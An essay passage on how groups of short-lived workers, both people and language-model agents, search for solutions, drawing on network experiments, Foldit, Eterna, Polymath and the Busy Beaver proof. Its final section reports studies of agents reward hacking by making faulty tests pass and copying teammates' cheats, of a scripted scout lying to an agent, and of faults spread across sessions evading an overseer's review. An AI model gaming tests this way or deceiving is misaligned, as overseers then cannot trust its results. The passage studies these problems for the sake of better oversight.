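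How much workers should see also depends on the problem. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with small local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration.

Partial isolation can also help by preserving two different lines of work until someone combines them. FunSearch's islands work on a similar principle. Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups to develop a virtual remedy for a virus, and the most complex remedies required products from two separate lines of development. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58% of people in partly connected groups discovered these remedies, but nobody did in groups where members could always see everyone's solutions. The task favoured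 partial isolation, though, because a group that converged on one line could never make the best remedies.

### Sharing facts and sharing answers

Workers can share what they have observed without sharing what they think it means. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) tested how networks affect the search for both facts and interpretations. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Each person could search a database of about 70 to 80 clues once a minute, send clues to their contacts and see their contacts' current answers. Participants earned more for every minute they had a correct answer registered, but they did not learn during the task whether an answer was right.

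The networks differed mainly in clustering, which is how much a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. The first had four tight groups of four with a few links between them. The second had similar groups arranged as a hierarchy. The third broke up the tight groups and added shortcuts across the network, and the fourth was a ring. The table shows estimates from 51 runs, adjusted for the problem and the players' experience.

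| Network | Times the group found each fact | Different theories | Group earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tight groups | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy of tight groups | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Shortcuts, less clustering | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring, no clustering | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

People in tight groups knew what the others had found, so they wasted fewer searches. But they also considered fewer theories, and people in clustered positions were more likely to copy wrong answers. On balance, clustering helped in this task because finding the facts was a large part of the work. The ring may have performed poorly partly because each person in it had only two contacts, compared with between three and four in the other networks.

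Shore and colleagues also suggest a way to reconcile Mason and Watts with Lazer and Friedman. The two studies reached different conclusions about efficiency, but in both, clustering was associated with less exploration of possible solutions.

One recommendation is that people share raw information widely but keep their working theories to themselves, although those who made it did not test this combination. In a debugging search, for instance, every worker could see the test results, but a worker who suspected a particular function would not tell the others. Information and theories can be hard to separate, because a theory usually determines which tests someone runs. A worker who sees twelve tests of the same function can guess what the others suspect.

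### Contact at intervals

An organiser can limit how often people see one another's work, instead of limiting whose work they see. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Everyone worked on their own route for 17 rounds. Members of some groups saw one another's routes every round, others saw them only every third round, starting with the fourth, and the rest never saw them. In a second set of trials, each person could also reload their own best earlier route with one click.

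| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes per group | Found it when people could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as groups with no contact, and the difference could be due to chance. Their average route was as good as that of groups in constant contact, and much better than that of groups with no contact. Intermittent contact therefore kept most of the benefit of copying without the loss of exploration.

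Even the person with the best route improved most in rounds with contact, as long as those rounds followed a period without it. A worse route can contain a correct stretch that the best one lacks, and after two rounds without contact there were more such stretches to borrow. Constant contact made the routes too similar for this kind of borrowing.

Letting people reload their best route raised the average quality but reduced the number of different routes by 20% to 29%. It also removed the advantage of intermittent contact, because people kept returning to what they already had. A shared workspace that always offers the best solution so far may have a similar effect, even if the workers can't see anything else.

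Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested the timing of disclosure in a real programming contest with 733 participants. The task was to write software for a bioinformatics problem. Under one set of rules, participants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest. Under another, solutions stayed secret until the end.

Compared with secrecy, early disclosure reduced participation and effort, perhaps because a competitor could profit from anyone's work. Participants also tried fewer approaches, and their results varied less. Average performance was nevertheless higher despite the reduced effort, because an automatic score showed which approaches worked and participants copied the best ones. The loss of motivation may matter less for model calls, which don't compete for prizes unless trained or instructed to, but the loss of variety could affect them just as much.

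### Language models that read full solutions

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) compared teams of identical models with mixed teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier. The agents worked on 11 automatically scored tasks, such as packing circles and finding short routes. Different models did best on different tasks, so a mixed team could cover more of them.

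The agents' work was combined in four ways. In a chain, each agent revised the previous one's solution. In the second method, one agent solved the problem, another reviewed the solution and a third refined it. In a debate, two agents proposed solutions and exchanged criticism, and a model then merged the results. In the last method, agents proposed solutions without seeing each other's, and the solutions were then merged once. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with choosing the best of several independent attempts.

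| Method | Identical models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of revisions | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent proposals, then a merge | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Ann and colleagues call the loss in mixed teams an interaction tax. They argue that agents that read complete solutions converge within one round, which removes the differences that made the mixed team useful. A team of identical models starts with fewer differences, so it has less to lose from this convergence.

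The evidence for this is thin, however. Most conditions had only five runs, and almost all of the gain for identical models in the first two methods came from one task, the Erdős overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. GPT-4o gave the same trivial constant function every time, and this happened to score better than what the other models usually wrote. Without that task, the average gains and losses of both methods shrink to 0.014 or less, and the advantage of mixed teams in a separate experiment falls from 0.188 to 0.014.

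The measurement of convergence is also indirect. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, but the lower figure was measured after a model had merged independent proposals. In debates, the distance was 0.312, about the same as without interaction. The rounds of debate on the Erdős problem provide better evidence, though from only one task. Scores improved while agents exchanged only criticism and fell when they read each other's full solutions.

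Criticism could help a lot when it led to a simple repair. One task was to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed teams in debate produced a valid solution in all ten runs, while teams of identical models did so in two. Another task was to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced. Mixed teams never produced a valid solution to this one, while teams of identical models did so in six of ten runs. Ann and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a model can find the fault, since adding up weights is easier than checking every set of three numbers. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because when Gemini reviewed its own work, valid solutions rose from 0% to 47% on the first task and from 0% to 73% on the second.

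These tasks also lack confirmed steps that teams can build on, such as the finished levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games. One agent's circle packing is a complete solution that other agents could use instead of their own.

### How the final answer is chosen

A team may find a good solution and then submit a different one. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated finding a solution from choosing which to submit by saving every candidate. Their agents received five rows of data and a description of the variables, and had to find the formula behind the data. On each of 100 problems, five agents took ten turns each, for a total of 50 calls to a small Qwen model. Each agent always saw its own earlier answers.

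Independent agents saw no answers from other agents. In a ring, each agent saw the latest answer from the agent before it. In a star, four agents each exchanged answers with a central agent. With complete visibility, every agent saw all answers from the previous round. Agents saw formulas and short explanations but no scores, so they couldn't tell which other agents were worth copying.

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means a formula is no better than always guessing the average and 1 means its error is a tenth as large. When the software chose the formula from any round that best fitted the training data, the ring scored 0.33 lower than independent agents, or roughly double the error. On the median problem, the difference was only 0.01. Neither the star nor complete visibility clearly differed from independent agents.

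The ring's result doesn't contradict Lazer and Friedman, whose ring was slow but did best in the end, because this ring wasn't slow. Its agents took turns, and each saw what its predecessor had just written, so a formula could pass from the first agent to all the others in a single round. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of taking turns.

The rule for choosing the final answer made a large difference. The table compares complete visibility with independence, using the same saved formulas each time.

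| How the software chose the answer | Complete visibility minus independence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit, any round | +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.34 |
| Best fit, last round only | −0.75 | −1.56 to −0.25 |
| Most common formula, last round | −0.78 | −1.59 to −0.28 |
| Most common formula, any round | −0.59 | −1.40 to −0.10 |

An organiser would conclude that full visibility was harmful if they kept only the last round, but would see no clear difference if they kept every round. The loss from discarding the earlier rounds was 0.84 greater for teams with full visibility than for independent agents. Relying on the most common formula is also risky when agents can copy one another, because copies of a bad idea can be mistaken for independent support.

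In Shi and colleagues' experiments, how the calls were divided among agents mattered more than whether the agents saw one another's work. Ten independent agents with five calls each scored 0.70 higher than one agent with 50 calls, and did better on 86 of the 100 problems. This is encouraging for short sessions, though the median gain was only 0.11.

Most of the formulas were poor. Five independent agents found a formula better than a constant guess on only 19 of the 100 problems, and ten found one on 38. The differences between these teams may therefore not carry over to teams that usually succeed. The researchers also ran a newer model, gpt-5.6-terra, with its reasoning turned off, on 41 problems. The ring again did worse than independent agents, and the results for the other two networks were too uncertain to rank.

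### What to reveal

Workers can see something between a full solution and nothing. The table lists five options and the most direct evidence for each.

| What workers see | Evidence from people | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | No direct test | AlphaEvolve improved after learning what size was achievable, but without a controlled comparison |
| Causes of failure | No direct test | Wang's failure records helped slightly; criticism in Ann and colleagues' mixed teams helped on one task and hurt on another |
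| Descriptions of methods | Written theories about a wheel narrowed the designs people tried | One packing team succeeded with a described idea, but without a controlled comparison |
| Full solutions | Results depend on the task and on how people copy | Mixed results in Ann and colleagues and Shi and colleagues |
| Full solutions after a delay | Intermittent contact worked well in Bernstein and colleagues; secrecy until the end of a contest increased variety but lowered average performance | Independent proposals followed by a merge gained almost nothing over choosing the best |

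Workers who see only one another's scores can learn that a better solution exists without all converging on it. If one worker's packing fills 80% of the rectangle and another's fills 87%, the first worker has a reason to try something new but can't copy the second. The drawback is that other workers have to rediscover the better method to use it.

Workers who read a description of a method still write their own versions, but they all have the same idea. Sharing the causes of failures, as SAT solvers do when they share clauses, should be less likely to make workers converge.

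Full solutions save the most work, but they are also the easiest to copy without thinking. Workers might instead copy only part of one. In the simulations in *How much to copy from others?*, agents that copied parts of solutions did better than agents that copied whole ones. Copying a part works only if it still makes sense in the solution it is copied into.

No experiment has compared all five options on the same task. As a next step, Ann and colleagues propose a similar comparison that would include scores, descriptions of methods, causes of failure and a late exchange of solutions.

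Delayed sharing has the best experimental support among people, but in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, group members stayed for all 17 rounds and kept working on their own routes. When workers last only ten minutes, an organiser would have to build the periods without sharing into the assignments. For example, two workers in a row could continue a branch without seeing any other, and the third could see the best solutions from several branches. The third worker would need enough time to read those solutions and apply what they learned.

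## Volunteer searches: Foldit, EteRNA and open mathematics projects

Anyone can join an online volunteer project for ten minutes and never come back, but people who stayed much longer did most of the work on the hard problems these projects have solved. The projects may therefore reveal less about short-lived workers than their open membership suggests.

### Foldit: searching for a shape by hand

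A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, normally the one with the lowest energy. Even a small protein can bend and twist in about 1,000 places, so no computer can try every combination. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington ran its folding calculations on volunteers' home computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein as it folded. In an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls volunteers writing in to say they could fold the protein better than the computer. The laboratory and its computer science colleagues then built Foldit, a game in which players try to fold proteins themselves.

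The state in Foldit is a three-dimensional model of the protein. Players pull on it, rotate parts, freeze parts they like and attach "rubber bands" that draw two parts together. They can run short automatic tools, such as "wiggle", which adjusts the whole shape to lower its energy. The score rises as the calculated energy falls, so it works as a verifier that updates with every move. Players can return to an earlier version and share structures with their team.

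In 2010, Foldit's developers published a comparison of players with their own automated search program on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. They measured how far the atoms in each side's best-scoring model were from their true positions. Players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. The program was closer on the other two, but its models were still basically wrong.

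One puzzle started with two neighbouring strands of the protein in each other's places, about 4.3 ångströms from the true structure. To swap them, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which made the score much worse before it improved. The top player spent about two hours and ended 1.4 ångströms from the true structure. The program had also produced some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high, much as a tree search can prune the right branch because of a low score. Its best-scoring model was 4.5 ångströms away.

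Only 8% of players made the swap. If each player independently had an 8% chance of making it, 36 players would be enough for a 95% chance that at least one succeeded.

Players did worse when they had to start from a completely unfolded chain. In another puzzle, they could choose among ten models produced by the program, and the best players picked the one closest to the true structure and improved it. The developers concluded that people were better at repairing a partly correct model than at starting from an unfolded chain.

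### A structure that had defeated crystallographers

In 2011, Foldit players worked on an enzyme from a monkey virus in the same family as HIV. Crystallographers had X-ray measurements of the enzyme, but these provide only part of the information needed to calculate its structure. A model already close to the correct structure can supply the rest. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011), in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, write that "countless attempts" with other models had failed before one from the players worked. The players needed ten days, according to ChemistryViews.

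The players could see only the energy score, which can be wrong. The X-ray data then provided a second, independent check on their model.

### Scripts that players copy and rewrite

Foldit players can save a series of moves as a script, called a recipe, and publish it for others to run or rewrite. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) tracked the use of recipes for three and a half months in 2010, during which 721 players ran them 158,682 times.

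The most popular script, Blue Fuse, changes how strongly atoms repel one another. Weak repulsion lets the protein collapse into a tighter shape, and strong repulsion then pushes apart atoms that have come too close. Repeating this helps the protein escape shapes that no small adjustment can improve. A player called vertex wrote Blue Fuse by modifying somebody else's script, Acid Tweeker, and other players then wrote their own versions of Blue Fuse. An earlier script had achieved a similar effect by tightening and releasing rubber bands, because Foldit's first script editor couldn't change the repulsion.

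Baker's laboratory had meanwhile developed nearly the same method, Fast Relax, but had not yet published it. Khatib and colleagues tested both on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse beat the laboratory's previous method but not Fast Relax. But when the researchers rebuilt Fast Relax with the simpler tools available in the game, Blue Fuse did better in runs of up to 200 seconds. Players ran Blue Fuse for 122 seconds on average.

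Two groups of researchers and players therefore arrived independently at much the same idea. This duplicated effort, but it also gave each group some evidence that the idea was sound.

A script lets a newcomer use in two minutes what took someone else weeks to develop, but the newcomer still has to judge when to use it. Khatib and colleagues found no script that produced a top model without human intervention, and the best players ran some scripts at different stages of a puzzle than other players did. For instance, a script that makes fine adjustments is useless on an unfolded chain, because the player will still have to bend the whole chain afterwards.

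### Designing new proteins

In a later series of puzzles, players had seven days to design a protein that doesn't exist in nature. They started from a straight chain and chose both the shape and the amino acids. Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues made 146 of these designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable structures (*De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, 2019).

| Designs | Tested | Folded successfully |
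|---|---|---|
| First round, made only of spirals (helices) | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Mixed structures, before changes to the game | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Mixed structures, after the changes | 97 | 46 (47%) |

These rates apply only to designs that had already passed a computer simulation of folding, so they say little about a typical player's design.

Before the mixed structures appeared, players had found that bundles of helices scored best, and competitive players had stopped trying anything else. Koepnick and colleagues then introduced a rule that at most half of a protein could consist of helices, and players responded with many new kinds of structure. Changing what the score rewarded restored diversity without hiding players' work from one another.

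But most of the new designs failed in the laboratory. The energy calculation had penalized strained shapes too little. Professional users had rarely noticed this because they built their models from pieces of natural proteins. The researchers corrected the calculation, limited players to 19 unstrained kinds of loop and added better tools. The success rate then rose from 11% to 47%. The rise can't be credited to any single change, because the researchers made these changes together and the players had gained experience in the meantime.

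The game saved each player's model every two to five minutes, so Koepnick and colleagues could reconstruct the searches. Players often went back to an earlier version and tried something else, so their searches formed trees with many branches. A typical automated design method had only two branching points. Foldit staff member bkoep adds in *The Foldit protein design paper*, a summary for players, that players routinely accepted huge drops in score along the way, while automatic methods accepted only small ones.

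### EteRNA: letting the laboratory keep score

Foldit's researchers discovered the flaw in their score only after many players had built on it. EteRNA, now called Eterna, gives players laboratory results as part of the game. Players design RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds as some letters pair up. They are given a target shape and propose sequences that might fold into it, then help choose which ones to make. Researchers synthesise those sequences and measure their shapes. Everyone can see the results, including those of failed designs. Treuille and Das (2014), who helped to found the project, call this a "massive open laboratory".

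At first the laboratory could make only 30 designs a month, so most proposals were never tested. By 2014 it could make a thousand a month, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2014). Players used the results to work out design rules, often by noticing visual patterns. Some of the rules initially made no scientific sense to the researchers, but players who followed them did better.

Lee and colleagues reported a test of these rules in 2014. They collected rules that players had proposed, wrote them as calculations and used machine learning to combine those that best predicted the laboratory results. The resulting program, EteRNABot, and the players then competed against existing design algorithms on a dozen new shapes over a year, and both did significantly better. At least part of what experienced players had learned could therefore be written down and applied by a worker with no experience.

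Algorithms probably couldn't have done some of the volunteers' work. According to Stanford Medicine's *journal to publish paper by video gamers* (2016), experienced players solved simulated puzzles that none of the tested algorithms could solve in days of computing. Players had also found that symmetrical shapes are harder to design, and the algorithms' results confirmed this.

### After AlphaFold

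In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as experiments could, which removed much of the need for Foldit's original puzzles. By then Foldit had largely moved to designing new proteins. Its developers added AlphaFold to the game in 2021, so players could check whether a sequence was likely to fold into the shape they wanted. Before that, the check required a large simulation after the puzzle ended.

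AI now competes with players in design as well. The review *Protein design and RNA design* (2025) describes a program based on AlphaFold 2 that generated hundreds of thousands of different ring-shaped protein scaffolds. The 56 successful Foldit designs covered 20 kinds of fold, which was unusually diverse in 2019, but a program like this can explore far more shapes than players.

Foldit players have more recently worked on fitting protein models to experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) describes a competition in which a Foldit team fitted a protein model to X-ray data more accurately than trained crystallographers, students and automatic programs. About 85% of published crystal structures contain detectable errors, and *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports that players improved some of these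 structures. Because players can compare their models with the data, they can correct a structure that is already mostly right, which is the kind of problem they were best at in 2010.

In *Drugit* (2025), players designed several thousand small molecules over ten rounds that might bind to a human protein. Experts and computer programs selected a few for synthesis, and one bound to the protein in the way its designer had intended. The players produced designs much faster than anyone could test them.

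Eterna players have also helped to train AI by contributing RNA sequences to the Ribonanza project. A laboratory measured a large collection that included these sequences, and researchers used the measurements to train models that predict RNA structure. The players' designs were useful as training data even when they did not fold as intended.

### Polymath: a proof in blog comments

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a hard mathematical problem together in public. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* explains that he wanted something different from projects in which each volunteer does a small, separate part of the work. He proposed looking for a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a generalised form of noughts and crosses. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991, but their proof used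 advanced tools from other fields.

Gowers asked participants to post short comments as soon as they had an idea, instead of working it out alone first. Failed ideas remained on the blog beside the successful ones, and participants collected results on a wiki. He announced a solution within six weeks. He and the writer Michael Nielsen counted about 800 substantive comments that 27 people had posted by then, totaling 170,000 words.

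Scientific American called it a disappointment that six professional mathematicians did most of the work in the Polymath project. But Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that nearly everyone who took part had written something influential, even though a small share of participants wrote most of the text. A person who leaves one good comment can therefore matter, provided someone who follows the whole discussion notices and develops it.

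Newcomers complained that they couldn't catch up. Reading all the comments at 250 words a minute would take more than 11 hours, not counting time to understand the mathematics. Skimming isn't easy either. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016) asked graduate students in applied mathematics to identify the comments that participants in several Polymath projects had marked as highlights. The students did only about as well as a computer program that used features of the comments.

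In the same study, Kloumann and colleagues compared these research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which people used the same method to solve olympiad problems. A small group of people did a larger share of the work in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths. The difficulty of the problems may explain this, but the research discussions also lasted much longer, so latecomers had more to read. They also suggest that rapid posting may have been less natural for research than long periods of thinking alone.

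### The Busy Beaver Challenge: a list that shrinks

Unlike Polymath, where newcomers had to read an argument, the Busy Beaver Challenge let them start from a list of separate unsolved cases. The project studied very small Turing machines, which are simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols follows a table of at most ten instructions. Some machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The project aimed to find how long a five-state machine can run on a blank tape and still stop.

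In 1989, two researchers found a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the record, somebody had to show that every other machine of this kind either stops by then or never stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers did this for 181,385,789 machines.

Tristan Stérin launched the project's website in 2022 with a public database of undecided machines. Contributors wrote programs called deciders that can each settle a whole family of machines. Many deciders look for a set of situations that includes the start, contains no situation in which the machine stops, and is closed, meaning no step leads out of it. For example, suppose a machine that reads 0 in state A always writes 0, moves right and stays in state A. If it starts in state A on a blank tape, it will always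 be in state A with zeros everywhere, so it never stops.

Everyone could measure progress by the number of machines left in the database, which fell whenever a decider settled some. At first, a decider's results counted only if an independent contributor had reproduced the program and somebody had written a proof that its method was correct. The project deliberately accepted this duplicated effort because one faulty decider could have wrongly closed thousands of open cases.

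In 2024, a contributor known as mxdys combined the volunteers' methods with new ones in a proof checked in full by the program Coq. The first version left 82 machines undecided, the second left one, and the third left none. Simple checks for loops settled about 97% of all the machines, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of those 13 runs for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to repeat.

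Earlier attempts show why a list of closed cases needs evidence. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev published a program that left 43 machines undecided, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code were undocumented, so others couldn't easily confirm that it had settled the rest correctly. His list and one of his methods were still very useful to the later project. In 2008, Joachim Hertel reported 100 undecided machines after settling 900 by hand. Blanchard and colleagues could find neither his program nor those 900 proofs, so anyone wanting to rely on his results would have had to repeat the work.

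Short-term volunteers can shorten a list of open cases without necessarily being able to finish it. By September 2025, the volunteers had settled all but about 1,214 of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines. One of those remaining was Antihydra, which starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This almost certainly never happens, but proving it would require new mathematics. Volunteers settle the easy cases first, so each new contributor faces harder ones.

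### The few who stay

In all these projects, a small group did much of the recorded work.

| Project | People involved | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Foldit scripts, 2010 | 721 players ran scripts | 26 of 5,488 scripts accounted for 43% of all runs |
| Foldit protein designs | 36 players created the 56 successful designs | One player was responsible for 10 |
| Polymath1 | 27 people wrote substantive comments | Six did most of the work |
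| Busy Beaver Challenge | About 400 people posted messages | 19 people made the key contributions and became authors |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which project was the most concentrated. In protein design, for instance, success was fairly widespread, and 19 of the 56 designs were joint work.

Khatib and colleagues don't report how long players stayed with Foldit, but the leading players clearly contributed for much longer than ten minutes. The creator of Blue Fuse ran it over 2,000 times in three and a half months, or about 19 times a day. The Busy Beaver proof took two years, and Georgiev, one of its co-authors, had published his list 22 years earlier.

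This doesn't prove that people who worked only briefly couldn't have done the same work, because volunteers choose when to leave, and those who stay may have been more able or more interested from the start. None of these projects limited people to short sessions and gave them handover notes, as Ought's relay did.

The Busy Beaver Challenge came closest to offering work that suits short sessions, because each undecided machine is a separate problem. Yet many newcomers felt overwhelmed by the project's disorderly chat, where people had posted about 135,000 messages. Short-term contributors depended on long-term ones, some of whom became "research maintainers" and kept track of what the group knew.

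Foldit teams divide a puzzle by stage, with some players specialising in the opening and others in the final polishing. A succession of short-lived workers could do the same, but they might fail at a search like the strand swap. Those two hours of work would take 12 workers at ten minutes each, and several of them would inherit a half-unravelled protein that scored worse than the one the first worker started with. A worker who saw only the scores would go back to the earlier version. To continue the branch, they would need a note explaining that the protein was unravelled on purpose, which strand had to move, and how far the score could fall before they should give up.

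## Errors and cheating in a shared search, and what an overseer can check

A worker who continues somebody else's branch has to take most of the inherited notes on trust. If a note is wrong, the worker builds on it, and the next worker inherits both the error and a result that seems to support it. In Ought's longest relay, a wrong line of code survived 41 players this way.

### Why inherited errors survive

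Suppose a worker has ten minutes and inherits 12 entries, each of which takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 24 minutes. If the worker checks two at random, six minutes remain for the search. If one of the 12 entries is wrong, the worker has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of missing it.

Language models read faster, but they may choose the wrong entries to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line notes about a business and let them look up the sources of two before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut. One note warned against repeating a targeted discount. In one version, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, and looking up the note's source would also have shown that record. Agents looked up the source in only about one episode in five, and they followed the outdated warning in about three out of four episodes.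 When Nakayashiki removed the warning but left the rest of the note, agents looked up its source about 70% of the time. Agents therefore seem less likely to check a note that sounds settled, which is a problem for lists of dead ends because they consist of such notes.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model repeats false claims from a shared store. Six agents wrote claims over six rounds, and another model then answered a question using only the store. When the store held one false claim and no true one, the model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases. When the store also held a true claim, the model gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases. That rose to 42% when there were three or more false claims and one true one. A workspace should therefore keep conflicting results side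 by side instead of removing one of them.

Agents also repeat claims they have read, so an overseer who counts supporting entries will overestimate the evidence. When Li and colleagues stopped agents running on Claude Opus 5 from reading the store, the agents made about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims in the store hardly changed (27 instead of 28). The extra claims agents made when they could read the store mostly agreed with claims already there.

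### One liar and one lone witness

Two experiments by Anthropic show why workers can't solve this just by trusting one another less. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each described part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lie rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

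In the second experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each fact that would have changed the decision was known to only one member. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

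Suppose three workers report that a program crashes only on large files, and a fourth reports that it crashes on an empty one. The fourth may have made a mistake, or may be the only one who tried an empty file. Telling workers to trust each other more makes them less likely to dismiss the fourth report if it is right, but more likely to accept it if it is wrong. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can prevent both errors. Human institutions make trust conditional, as when courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

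The two cases differ in that the lying scout contradicted other scouts about the same thing, while the lone group members knew something that nobody else had observed. A worker could therefore doubt a report that other workers contradict, and test one that nobody else is in a position to confirm. Reputation is harder to use, because a worker that stops after ten minutes has no reputation to lose.

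### How cheating spreads

A shared record can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, as some of AlphaEvolve's programs did with their verifiers. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. The sessions were fairly short, with at most 20 tool calls per agent.

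Agents that worked alone, all running gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when this file was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

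Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw, and the effect was smaller but still large.

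| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for related models or other tasks. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

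Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected", and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. In a separate test, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That test had no comparison group, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. Rejection may have little effect because a rejected cheat still shows the reader working code that passes the test. Vaid did not try removing rejected cheats from the record.

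Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When the record had no labels, a chat warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record already labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheats among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the remaining agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

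The temptation to cheat on these problems was unusually strong because honest code could never pass, whereas in most searches it can. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes a swarm of agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. This evidence is hard to interpret because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

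### Short sessions and faults that span them

Ought argued for short tasks on the grounds that an overseer can judge each one in minutes. If workers communicate only in writing, the overseer can also read everything a worker received and everything it passed on, or give the same material to a second worker and compare the results.

Switching to a new worker may also make cheating less likely to carry over from one problem to the next. When Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

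The objection is that each session may look fine even when the combined result is faulty. Suppose one worker saves a table of the tests' expected answers to help with debugging. Another makes the program faster by having it look up known results instead of calculating them. A third tidies the files by putting all the tables in one folder, where the program now finds the expected answers. The program is then cheating on the tests, even if no worker intended it, and an overseer who read any one session would probably have approved it.

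Reading more sessions together helps only up to a point. A hundred sessions contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can check every combination. Searching the record for a known error won't find all the damage either, because a worker can rely on a false claim without mentioning it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how errors spread among agents, separates repeating a false claim from relying on it as a premise. Notes may also omit what drove a choice, since models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

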